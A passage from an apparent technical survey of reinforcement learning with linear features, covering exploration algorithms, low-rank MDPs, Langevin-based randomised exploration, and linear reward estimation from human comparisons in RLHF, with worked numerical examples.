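In the process with X, Y and Z, this gives 0.80 in all three states when w is standard normal. Left and right then have the same expected bonus, as they must, whereas the old bonus gave b and 2b.

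This bonus still needs a cap. Without one, the bonus at each step must exceed a regression error that grows with the sum of all later bonuses, so the bonuses grow exponentially with H. A direct cap would make the expectation nonlinear again. Golowich and Moitra replace it by a combination of maxima,

max_a uᵀφ(s, a) + max_a vᵀφ(s, a) − max_a (u + v)ᵀφ(s, a).

Suppose there are two actions, with scores of 3 and 0 under u and 0 and 1 under v. The combination is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. If the 3 becomes 300, the combination is 300 + 1 − 300, which is still 1. A large multiple of a poorly explored direction u can therefore raise the bonus only up to a limit set by v. When the same action scores highest under both u and v, the combination is 0, so the algorithm adds versions with the signs reversed.

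With A actions, a more elaborate version of this construction leads to a guarantee of order

Hd²·(H⁴B³d√A/ε)^{12A+4}

episodes, where B bounds the length of any weight vector whose values lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed number of actions this is polynomial, and it was the first such result for complete processes without reachability. But even with two actions the exponent is 28, and for d = H = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 10¹⁷⁵ episodes. Mhammedi and colleagues also object to the bound B, citing an argument by Wu and colleagues that completeness does not by itself keep the weights of Q-functions short.

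Mhammedi and colleagues allow any number of actions but require deterministic transitions. The starting state and rewards can be random. Wu and colleagues had already studied this case, but their algorithm relied on a routine for maximising a linear function over the features of all states and actions. Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state for given weights, which is trivial if the actions can be listed.

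Its exploration phase ignores the environment's rewards and uses rewards of its own. Because transitions are deterministic too, the regression targets then contain no noise, and least squares is exact for every feature vector in the span of those in the data. The algorithm works forward through the steps. At step h it

1. takes a direction perpendicular to the feature vectors found so far,
2. uses the feature's component in that direction, with either sign, as the only reward, and plans for it by value iteration,
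3. runs the resulting policies and checks how often they produce features outside the known span.

If the planned policy leaves the span often enough in some perpendicular direction, the algorithm adds a new direction to the span, which can happen at most d times per step. If the planned policy rarely leaves the span in any perpendicular direction, no other policy can leave it much more often. The planned policy is the best one from almost every starting state, so the test also detects directions in which a policy can leave the span from only some starting states.

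In a second phase, the algorithm estimates the true reward weights by ridge regression and plans with the estimated rewards. It uses d policies per step, chosen so that every other policy's average features are approximately a linear combination of theirs with coefficients between −2 and 2. Only the reward weights need to be bounded, so the assumption on B is unnecessary. The total number of episodes is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε and does not depend on the number of actions. Estimating the rewards alone takes at least about d⁵H³/ε² episodes, or 10¹⁰ in the example.

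With random transitions, the regression is no longer exact. Small gaps in coverage at one step can then grow at the next, and Mhammedi and colleagues know of no way to prevent this under completeness alone.

### Skipping states where the action hardly matters

For linear Qπ, efficient algorithms had long been known for learners with a simulator. It was an open problem whether ordinary episodes are enough, even with unlimited computing time, until *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) showed that they are. The paper also showed that an MDP with linear Qπ can differ from a linear MDP only because of states where the choice of action hardly matters.

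The argument resembles the proof of Proposition 5.1 by Jin and colleagues, which compares two policies that take different actions in a single state s₀. If Qπ is linear and the values of the two actions differ by at least α under some policy, the same comparison shows that the probability of moving to s₀ is linear, with weights of order 1/α. If the two values are equal under every policy, the comparison does not restrict this probability.

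The range of a state is the largest such gap over all policies and pairs of actions. In the example with up and down, the starting state has range 0. If we make the down action a copy of the up action, no policy's value changes and the process becomes a linear MDP. In general, following a fixed policy in the states whose range is below α lowers the value by at most about Hα in total. The learner can therefore skip these states, treating the moves through them as one long transition whose reward is the sum of the rewards along the way.

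The learner does not know the ranges, because they depend on every policy's weights. Weisz and colleagues show that the weights of roughly 4d log log d policies per step determine the ranges up to a factor of √(2d). Their algorithm, SkippyEleanor, adds a guess of these weights to Eleanor's optimisation problem and then tests the guess on new episodes. If the predictions fail, the algorithm finds a direction in which no policy's weights can be large, which narrows later guesses. Such failures can happen only about d times per step, up to logarithmic factors.

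SkippyEleanor needs at most Õ(H¹¹d⁷/ε²) steps of interaction, which is 10²⁰ in the example. It is not computationally efficient, and replacing Eleanor with LSVI-UCB would not be enough to make it so, because the regression targets would still depend on the guess in a highly nonlinear way. *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* instead relies on a classification routine, but Ke and colleagues point out that this routine can be NP-hard to implement.

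### The same idea for recorded data

Skipping also helps a learner that has only recorded data. Tkachuk and colleagues assume linear Qπ and good coverage, meaning that no policy visits any state–action pair more than C₀ times as often as the behaviour policy that produced the data. Foster and colleagues had shown in 2022 that these two assumptions are not enough if the data consist of isolated transitions, because the amount of data required can then grow with the number of states.

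Whole episodes avoid this lower bound because they show what happened after a skipped state. Suppose the rule is to skip the next state with probability 1, the one after it with probability 0.7 and the third with probability 0. The regression target is then

0.3·(two rewards + estimated value of the second state) + 0.7·(three rewards + estimated value of the third state).

Computing it requires consecutive rewards and states from the same episode.

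The learner keeps every skipping rule consistent with the data. To find a good policy, it picks the rule that gives the highest value in the starting state. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári introduced this method in an earlier paper, and Tkachuk and colleagues improve its guarantee to about C₀³H⁷d³/ε² episodes.

To estimate the value of a given policy, the learner picks the rule under which skipping changes the policy's estimated value least, on average over the recorded states. It doesn't pick the rule with the highest estimate, because that estimate need not be right. This method needs about C₀⁵H⁷d³/ε² episodes and knowledge of the behaviour policy. For C₀ = d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10¹⁷ episodes, compared with 10¹⁵ for the previous method. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a result by Jia and colleagues that the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H if only the evaluated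 policy's Q-function is linear, rather than every policy's. Neither method has a known efficient implementation, since the set of consistent rules is not convex.

### Freezing the policy

Ke and colleagues gave the first computationally efficient algorithm for linear Qπ with deterministic transitions, finitely many actions, and no simulator. Starting states and rewards can be random, as in the algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues. Standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart fit this description because their randomness comes mostly from the starting position.

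Policy iteration estimates Q^π from the total rewards that followed an action. Once the policy changes, the old totals describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. With a simulator, the learner can return to the same state and collect a new total, but in ordinary episodes it may never see that state again. Frozen Policy Iteration keeps the old totals correct.

The algorithm calls an action covered if its uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is below a threshold. The agent takes an uncovered action if the state has one. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value, always using the data that first sufficed to cover all actions in that state, so its choice there stays fixed. After each episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which the agent took an uncovered action and records only the total reward from that step on. The choices in all later states on the path were already fixed.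 Since transitions are deterministic, every future policy would follow the same path after the recorded action, so the recorded total remains a valid sample of that action's value.

At most Õ(d²H⁴/ε²) episodes have a loss above ε. In the example, this bound is 10⁸, as it is for Eleanor. A version with several thresholds has regret Õ(dH³√K) over K episodes. Its running time is polynomial and proportional to the number of actions. In Ke and colleagues' simulations of the cart and an inverted pendulum, the algorithm performed better with freezing than without it.

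If transitions are random, the same action can later lead to a state the agent has not covered. The policy in that state may still change, which would make the recorded total out of date.

### Where no efficient algorithm is known

The table covers learners that explore through ordinary episodes.

| Assumption | Transitions | Number of actions | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Deterministic | Any, if the best action for given weights is easy to find | Mhammedi and colleagues |
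| Completeness | Random | Fixed | Golowich and Moitra |
| Completeness | Random | Large | Only with reachability (Francis) |
| Linear Qπ | Deterministic | Finite | Ke and colleagues |
| Linear Qπ | Random | Any, even two | None known |

Random transitions are thus the main obstacle under both assumptions. The open cases may be computationally hard. Weisz and colleagues suggest that a reduction from satisfiability might prove this for linear Qπ, as one did for linear Q⋆. Under linear Bellman completeness, Golowich and Moitra find it unusual that an algorithm for two actions does not extend efficiently to many, and they leave open whether a better algorithm will close this gap or a lower bound will explain it.

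## Linear features in practice

The guarantees so far assume that someone has supplied a suitable feature map. In a small, well-understood problem, an engineer can write one down. For a battery that holds 0 to 100 units of energy, "hat" features use a grid point every 10 units and represent each level by interpolating between the two nearest points. A level of 34 has 0.6 in the feature for 30, 0.4 in the feature for 40 and zeros elsewhere. A linear function of these eleven features is a straight line between neighbouring grid points, so it can closely approximate smooth functions of the level. But the same grid for six batteries needs 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, features, so for larger problems researchers usually take φ from a neural network.

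### How small d can be

A linear MDP needs enough features to express every transition probability. *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework* (Lee and Oh, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of features, d. Let S be the number of states and U the largest number of states that any single action can lead to. If every state is a possible outcome of some action, then d is at least S/U. Lee and Oh round S/U down, but a short argument proves the bound without rounding.

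The transition probabilities form a matrix with one row per state–action pair and one column per next state. With d features, the matrix has rank at most d, so we can choose at most d rows and write every other row as a weighted sum of them. If a state has probability zero in all the chosen rows, it has probability zero in every row, so no action leads to it. Each of the S states must therefore have positive probability in at least one chosen row. Each row has at most U positive entries, so S ≤ dU.

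RiverSwim, a standard test problem, is a longer corridor with a current. Swimming left always succeeds. Swimming right usually moves the agent forward with probability 0.35, leaves it in place with probability 0.6 and carries it back with probability 0.05. With 100 states, U is 3 and the bound requires at least 34 features, but the true minimum is 100. Swimming left leads with certainty to each of the first 99 states, which gives 99 independent rows, and swimming right from the last state adds another. The bound is also too low in Lee and Oh's nine-state example, where S/U is 3 but the matrix has rank 8.

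This qualifies the claim that regret in a linear MDP does not depend on the number of states. The bounds contain d instead of S, as Lee and Oh acknowledge, but d grows with S if U stays fixed. Linear features may weaken the guarantee, because the number of episodes needed grows with d² for the best linear algorithms and with SA for the best tabular ones. For RiverSwim, d² is 10,000 and SA is 200. The linear guarantee is better only if d² < SA, which requires U to exceed √(S/A). With a million states and four actions, this means that some action must have more than 500 possible outcomes.

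In a grid world where the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, U is at most 5. For Go, Lee and Oh assume 10⁴⁰⁰ states and conclude that d is at least about 10³⁹⁷. Their count is too high if a state is a board position. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², positions. Even with this lower count, the required d is enormous.

If there are infinitely many states and each action has finitely many outcomes, no finite d is enough. If outcomes spread over a continuous region, the argument above gives a lower bound on d equal to the volume of the state space divided by the largest volume that one action can reach. Lee and Oh multiply this ratio by 2^p in p dimensions and subtract 1. This cannot be right, because a single feature is enough when every action leads to a uniformly random point between 0 and 1, but their formula requires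 more than one.

The remedy is to reuse what the learner learns about repeated parts of the environment. In RiverSwim, the 98 inner states all behave alike, so three small sub-problems describe the whole river. This reduces the factor d³ inside the square root of the regret bound from a million to at most 81, but the learner has to know in advance which parts match.

### Learning the features while exploring

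A small number of features can be enough when every action has a huge number of possible outcomes, as can happen when the state is a camera image. Suppose a robot moves among 100 positions, and each position can produce a million different images that no other position produces. Then S is 100 million. If a move can end in any of three positions, it has three million possible outcomes, so U is three million and S/U is only about 33. One hundred features, the probabilities of ending up in each position, are enough to express the transitions. But to compute them, the robot must recognise its position from an image, and it doesn't start out knowing how.

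A low-rank MDP formalises this situation. Its transitions have the same form as a linear MDP's, P(s′ | s, a) = φ⋆(s, a)ᵀμ⋆(s′), but the learner does not know φ⋆. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) describes the resulting circularity. The agent needs good features to explore well, but learning them requires varied data, which only exploration provides.

Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, alternate between the two tasks. They discount rewards by γ per step and assume that the learner knows the reward function and a set M of candidate pairs (φ, μ) that contains the true one. In each episode, their algorithm, Rep-UCB,

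1. follows the current policy, stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ, then takes two uniformly random actions and records both transitions,
2. finds the pair (φ̂, μ̂) in M that gives all recorded transitions the highest likelihood,
3. recomputes the matrix Λ from the recorded actions with the new features φ̂,
4. sets the bonus to α√(φ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̂), capped at 2,
5. plans in the learned model with the reward plus the bonus, which gives the next policy.

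The bonus has the same form as in LSVI-UCB but gives a weaker guarantee. If φ̂ gives an unvisited corner of a building the same features as a familiar hallway, the bonus in the corner is small, even though the model's predictions there may be completely wrong. So the estimates are not optimistic in every state. Uehara and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the bonus is large enough on average along the paths the policy takes in the learned model. This makes the estimated value nearly optimistic in the starting state, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n over n episodes. The features also change between episodes, so the determinant argument no longer applies to the algorithm's own Λ. The proof applies it to a matrix built from φ⋆, which is not available to the algorithm.

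The number of samples is of order d⁴A² ln|M| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For d = A = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a total reward of at most 1, this is 10¹³ times ln|M|. The corresponding figure for Flambe, the previous best algorithm that relied on the same maximum-likelihood step, is 10⁴⁸. The factor A² comes from the random actions, which LSVI-UCB does not need. The analysis treats step 2 as a single operation, but no known method is certain to find the best candidate when the candidates are neural networks.

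Other algorithms relax different parts of this scheme. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (Modi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that learns φ without modelling the full dynamics, though Uehara and colleagues point out that it needs stronger assumptions about the transitions. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) introduces ReLEX, which never does worse than a comparable method without representation learning, but does strictly better only if the candidate features cover the state–action space well enough.

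Uehara and colleagues also treat recorded data, where their algorithm subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it. The amount of data needed to compete with a policy π is proportional to

C = max_x E_π[(xᵀφ⋆)²] / E_data[(xᵀφ⋆)²],

which is large if π relies on a feature direction x that the data barely contain. A user cannot compute C, because it depends on the unknown φ⋆.

### Random weights instead of a bonus

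When a neural network supplies the features, any method with an explicit bonus has to rebuild Λ from all its past data each time training changes them. Randomised least-squares value iteration adds noise to the regression instead of using a bonus. Before each episode, the agent perturbs its data and fits the value functions from the last step to the first. During the episode, it takes the action with the highest estimated value at each step.

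In the ridge regression example from the first section, the agent has tried (1, 0) nine times and has never tried (0.6, 0.8). Suppose it adds standard normal noise to the recorded rewards and also randomises the point towards which the regularisation term pulls the weights. Without this second noise, the weight of the unsampled direction would stay at zero. The fitted weights then have mean θ̂ and covariance Λ⁻¹, so the estimate for an action has standard deviation √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is the uncertainty in the earlier table. Between these two actions, the agent chooses the new one with probability 41%, although its expected reward is lower.

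Like the bonus in LSVI-UCB, the noise propagates from later steps to earlier ones, so the agent can persist toward an uncertain state many steps away. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) develops several algorithms that use this idea. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) perturbs the rewards several times and uses the highest of the resulting estimates, so the method is optimistic without computing a bonus. However, this method must draw fresh noise for the entire history at every update.

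Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, moved the noise from the data to the training procedure. Their method, Langevin Monte Carlo, is gradient descent with a random kick at each step:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2ητ)·ξ,

where L is the regression loss, η the step size, τ the temperature and ξ a vector of independent standard normal numbers. With small steps and enough of them, the weights end up distributed in proportion to exp(−L(w)/τ). For the ridge regression loss this is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance (τ/2)Λ⁻¹. The learner thus samples from the right ellipsoid without computing Λ or its inverse. The same update works for any network that gradient descent can train.

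In a linear MDP, the method has regret Õ(√(d³H³T)), the same order as LSVI-UCB. The basic version guarantees this bound with a probability of at most 88%, because a single sample is optimistic only some of the time. Taking the highest of several samples removes this limit. For H = 10, 100,000 episodes and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires 143 samples.

The number of gradient steps is a greater obstacle. It must be proportional to the ratio of Λ's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, because gradient descent moves slowly in directions with little data, where exploration needs the noise. This ratio can grow as fast as the number of episodes. In their experiments, Ishfaq and colleagues took four steps per update on a simple chain and one on Atari games, and used a variant of the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. The theorem does not cover either change. On chains of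 up to 100 states, with a tiny reward at the near end and a large one at the far end, their method kept its performance as the chain grew, while two other randomised methods quickly got worse. On eight Atari games, it was competitive with seven baselines and clearly ahead in two games, Gravitar and Venture.

### A test on simulated robots

*Langevin Soft Actor-Critic* (LSAC; Ishfaq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to continuous actions, where the agent cannot list and compare every option. An actor network chooses actions, and several critic networks estimate Q. LSAC trains the critics with Langevin noise and uses a randomly chosen critic for each update of the actor. The critics predict a distribution of future reward instead of only its mean. They also learn from artificial data: a diffusion model generates it, and LSAC then adjusts it towards actions with higher estimated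 value.

The main experiment used six tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a simulated body learns to run, swim, hop or walk. All algorithms used networks of the same size and trained for a million steps with each of ten random seeds. The table gives the highest average return, with 90% confidence intervals for the two strongest algorithms overall.

| Task | LSAC | DSAC-T | REDQ | DIPO | SAC | TD3 | PPO | TRPO |
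|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17,948 ± 1,724 | 12,703 ± 1,711 | 10,022 | 9,329 | 10,543 | 9,034 | 6,560 | 6,534 |
| Ant | 7,411 ± 155 | 6,153 ± 211 | 6,091 | 5,459 | 5,297 | 4,839 | 3,055 | 3,271 |
| Swimmer | 151 ± 11 | 129 ± 9 | 134 | 114 | 76 | 102 | 76 | 60 |
| Walker2d | 6,143 ± 394 | 5,880 ± 411 | 4,598 | 4,921 | 4,535 | 4,625 | 3,182 | 2,228 |
| Hopper | 3,839 ± 537 | 3,327 ± 588 | 3,002 | 3,138 | 2,919 | 2,604 | 2,315 | 2,096 |
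| Humanoid | 8,545 ± 740 | 9,028 ± 792 | 7,213 | 5,012 | 6,807 | 4,455 | 1,018 | 4,459 |

LSAC has the highest score on five tasks, but only two of these, HalfCheetah and Ant, have an LSAC interval that overlaps with no competitor's. On Swimmer, LSAC's interval overlaps with REDQ's, which is 134 ± 22.

It is also hard to say how much of LSAC's lead comes from Langevin sampling. Performance fell significantly when Ishfaq and colleagues replaced the distributional critics with ordinary ones, and it fell on Ant and Swimmer when they stopped adjusting the artificial actions. Replacing the Langevin sampler with plain Adam lowered the score on HalfCheetah, but the sampler differs from Adam in its drift term as well as its noise. Changing the temperature by a factor of 10,000 had little effect on the same task. A test in a maze with two goals gives more direct evidence of exploration. LSAC found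 paths to both, and DIPO was the only baseline that also did.

These results also do not test the linear theory. The simulated bodies have continuous states and deterministic dynamics, so by Lee and Oh's argument no finite feature map makes the tasks linear MDPs.

Theorists have extended randomised exploration to Q-learning (*Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning*, 2025) and to Gaussian processes (*No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, 2025). Gaussian processes correspond to linear models with possibly infinitely many features.

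### When the agent does not need to explore

Some problems need neither a bonus nor noise. Suppose the battery's owner buys and sells electricity without affecting its price. The owner knows how each trade changes the stored energy and how much money the trade makes at a given price, and has to learn only how prices move. At the end of a day, the owner can calculate what any other strategy would have earned at that day's prices.

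*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a purely greedy learner is enough in such problems. The paper splits the state into an endogenous part x, such as the stored energy, and an exogenous part ξ, such as the price. The next ξ depends only on the current one. The reward and the next x are known functions of the state, the action and ξ.

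Every strategy gives the battery owner the same information about prices, so the owner cannot get stuck the way a greedy agent can at the left wall of the corridor. Some prices may be rare and poorly estimated, but they are equally rare under every strategy, including the best one, so the errors that matter shrink however the owner trades.

With finitely many states, the greedy learner estimates the transition probabilities of ξ from counts and plans as if these estimates were correct. Its regret is Õ(H²|Ξ|√K), where |Ξ| is the number of exogenous states. This bound does not involve the number of endogenous states or actions.

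For continuous x, the algorithm LSVI-PE works with the state just after the action and before the next price, which here is the amount of energy after the trade. The designer picks N of these states as anchors, such as the grid points of the hat features. Before each episode, the algorithm uses the estimated price probabilities to compute the target at every anchor, then fits one weight vector per price by least squares. The matrix in this regression, Σφφᵀ over the anchors, takes the place of Λ but does not depend on the states the agent visits. The designer fixes it in advance, choosing anchors whose features span every direction, so there is no unsampled direction for a bonus to reward.

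The regret is Õ((√(N/λ₀) + √d)·|Ξ|H√K), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the anchor matrices. For the hat features, the matrix is the identity, so λ₀ = 1. The theorem also requires that one step of the process transforms the features of the anchors linearly, a condition that resembles completeness. If the features violate this condition, the regret gains an error term proportional to K. In simulations of storage control with three horizons, LSVI-PE consistently outperformed a version with optimism.

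Liang and colleagues also show that the result depends on the learner knowing both the reward function and the effect of actions on x. If either is unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has regret proportional to K on at least one problem. A trader large enough to move the price would violate the assumptions too, because different trades would have led to different prices.

### Checking a proposed feature map

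None of the theorems tells a practitioner whether a given φ is good enough. Three measurements help.

The held-out Bellman error that Steier recommends tests whether the regression targets are close to linear, but it is hard to interpret because it also includes the randomness of the next state. If an action leads to states worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, even perfect features leave a mean squared error of 25. A better test is to fit a much more flexible model to the same targets. If it predicts held-out targets clearly better, φ is missing useful features. Repeating the comparison with several random weight vectors at the next step comes closer to testing completeness, which concerns all linear value functions, not only the current estimate. But a small error on recorded data is little evidence about states the data do not cover, such as the one rewarded leaf in the binary tree of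 Du and colleagues.

The eigenvalues of Λ show which directions in feature space have little data. Each equals λ plus the sum of the squared components of the recorded feature vectors along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue near λ means there is almost no data in that direction. The cause may be poor exploration or redundant features. If two features are always equal, one eigenvalue stays at λ however much the agent explores. Λ does not include rewards or next states, so its eigenvalues cannot be used to detect that φ is wrong. For example, if φ is a single feature that equals 1 everywhere, the eigenvalue soon becomes large and almost no uncertainty remains, although φ cannot distinguish any two actions.

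A practitioner can also enlarge φ in stages and compare the rewards that the agent collects. If rewards keep rising with d, the smaller maps were probably not expressive enough. If they keep rising until d is close to the number of states in a small version of the task, a table would work as well. Rewards may fall with a larger map simply because it has more weights, which take more data to estimate. They may also level off while φ is still inadequate, because exploration failed at every size. For example, an agent that never leaves the left wall of the corridor earns 0.3 per episode with either five features or five hundred.

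## Fitting a linear reward to recorded human comparisons

So far the learner has observed its rewards. In RLHF, people only state which of several responses they prefer, and the learner often has to rely on recorded comparisons, so it cannot try a new response to see how people like it.

Zhu and colleagues analyse this setting for a linear reward θ⋆ᵀφ(s, a), where s is the prompt, a is the response and φ is a fixed feature map. Their main finding is that the estimated reward can fit the compared pairs ever more accurately while the policy based on it never improves.

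### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let zᵢ be the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model gives this choice the probability σ(θᵀzᵢ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}). The probability of all n recorded choices is the product of these terms, so the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ minimizes

ℓ(θ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−θᵀzᵢ)).

The gradient of this loss is −Σ(1 − σ(θᵀzᵢ))zᵢ. Gradient descent therefore moves θ along each zᵢ in proportion to the probability the current model assigns to the opposite choice. A choice with a predicted probability of 95% has a weight of 0.05, and one with a predicted probability of 10% has a weight of 0.9.

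The loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima. But if the data contain only one comparison in some direction, a larger weight always fits that comparison better, and the loss has no minimum. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit the length of θ to a constant B. They also require the weights to sum to zero, which fixes the arbitrary constant in the reward when every response has its own feature.

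### What the error bound measures

Let xᵢ be the feature difference between the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ_D be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where ‖v‖² = vᵀ(Σ_D + λI)v, λ > 0 is a small constant, and C does not depend on the problem. Since vᵀΣ_Dv is the average of (vᵀxᵢ)², the left side is essentially the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward gaps on the compared pairs.

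The proof works by comparing the noise in the gradient with the curvature of the loss. The gradient of the average loss at θ⋆ would be zero without noise, and with n comparisons its size is about √((d + log(1/δ))/n). An error of size e in the weights can therefore lower the average loss by at most about e times the gradient's size, while the curvature raises the loss by an amount of order γe². Since the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ⋆, the error e of θ̂ is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/γ.

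The constant γ is the smallest possible value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u is a reward gap. It is 1/4 if all gaps are zero. If feature vectors have length at most L, gaps can reach 2LB, and 1/γ is 2 + e^{2LB} + e^{−2LB}. (The lemma has LB in the exponents, but its proof needs 2LB.) If the largest gap is 4, 1/γ is about 57. At that gap, people choose the better response 98% of the time, so their choices contain little information about the exact size of the gap.

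Liu and colleagues give d = 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. With 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.2, and multiplying it by the smallest possible 1/γ, which is 4, gives 0.8. An error of that size is the difference between a 50% and a 69% preference.

The bound does not limit the error in feature directions along which no compared pair differs. If the two responses in every recorded pair have the same length, the loss is the same for any weight on length. An error in that weight does not change the norm, so the bound holds however large the error is. When every response has its own feature, the data form a graph with responses as nodes and compared pairs as edges. The data determine all reward gaps if this graph is connected, but if it splits into two groups, the data contain no information about the reward gap between them.

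InstructGPT's developers also trained φ, which makes the reward nonlinear in the trained parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows.

### A greedy policy that never improves

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt, four responses and true weights θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The data consist of n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one comparison of a₂ with a₃.

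| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ determine the second weight accurately, but the first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₂ is worse than a₃, a person prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so the estimate is as large as the length limit allows. With B = 2, the estimate is about 1.36, which gives the last column. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then chooses a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with a₄.

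The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 however large n is. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. Their written proof covers only n above 500, but the greedy policy fails whenever the first estimated weight is positive, which is nearly certain for smaller n too if a₂ wins.

The estimate still converges in the theorem's norm. The error in the first weight is 2.36, but only one comparison in n involves this weight, so it contributes 2.36/√n to the norm, which is 0.24 for n = 100 and 0.024 for n = 10,000. Zhu and colleagues confirmed both effects in simulations with n from 10 to 500, repeating each sample size 100 times.

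They connect the example with reward over-optimization, which Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. As training raised a policy's score on a learned reward model, the true reward first rose and then fell. The counterexample shows one way this could happen, although a gap that depends on a single comparison is an extreme case.

### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues choose the policy whose lower estimate of value is highest. Steier explains that the optimism used in the earlier sections is harmful here because a learner restricted to recorded data cannot try an overestimated action and correct the error, as an exploring agent would. It ends up with a policy that relies on poorly supported actions.

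Let m be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy gives. The pessimistic value of the policy is its lowest value over all weights in the ellipsoid around θ̂:

θ̂ᵀ(m − v) − f√((m − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(m − v)).

The radius f is the right-hand side of the error bound, and v is a reference vector that the user chooses. This example uses the case where a₂ beat a₃, with n = 10,000, λ = 1/n and v = (0, 0, 0). For illustration, it sets f = 5/√n = 0.05, which is much smaller than the theorem requires.

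| Response | Estimated reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.46 | 3.54 | −2.08 |
| a₂ | 1.36 | 3.54 | −2.18 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The learner now picks a₄, the best response, even though no recorded comparison includes it. Linearity makes this possible, because a₄ differs from a₃ by the same feature vector as a₁ from a₂. The penalty for a₁ and a₂ stays at 3.54 as n grows, because their first weight is still estimated from only one comparison. For n below about 2,500, the penalty for a₄ exceeds 0.1, and the learner picks a₃, which is only 0.1 worse.

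In general, the loss of the chosen policy has two sources. The learner may underestimate the best policy or overestimate the one it chooses. A greedy learner might choose any policy, so it needs data that cover all of them. A pessimistic learner does not overestimate its choice as long as the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, so only the error for the best policy matters. Zhu and colleagues prove that its loss is at most of order

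κ√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where κ is the square root in the penalty, evaluated for the best policy. The coverage condition is that κ is bounded, so the data must cover the average features of the best policy relative to v, but not those of other policies.

They also prove that for d > 6, κ ≥ 2 and large enough n, every method loses at least about κ√(d/n) on some problem. The pessimistic rate is therefore optimal in d, n and κ, but its exponential dependence on the reward range, through γ, does not appear in the lower bound. At this rate, a loss of 0.1 with κ = 2 and d = 4,096 requires about 1.6 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

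The choice of v matters a great deal. Comparisons cannot determine the weight of a feature that is the same for every response, and with v = 0 such a feature would make every penalty huge. Subtracting a v that has the same value for that feature removes it. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb, but this fails in their own counterexample, where the most common vector is that of a₂. Relative to a₂, the pessimistic value is 0.05 for a₁ and −4.80 for a₄, so the learner picks a₁ and loses 1.0. It would pick a₁ even if a₃ had won the single comparison. This does not contradict the theorem, because κ is about 71 for this v and grows with √n.

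Choosing v = 0 is not always safe either. If the first true weight were 1 instead of −1, a₁ would be the best response. For large n, the pessimistic learner with v = 0 would still pick a₄ and lose 1.0 every time, while the greedy learner would make a mistake of that size only 27% of the time. Pessimism thus helps in the counterexample because the reference response, a₃, is nearly as good as the best one. A learner that can still request comparisons could instead request more comparisons between a₂ and a₃.

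### The effect of a penalty for leaving the reference policy

For neural networks, the pessimistic value is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in InstructGPT's training, which keeps the policy close to the original model, has a similar effect. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a reference policy π₀. With a penalty of strength 1/η, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | s)·exp(η·r(s, a)).

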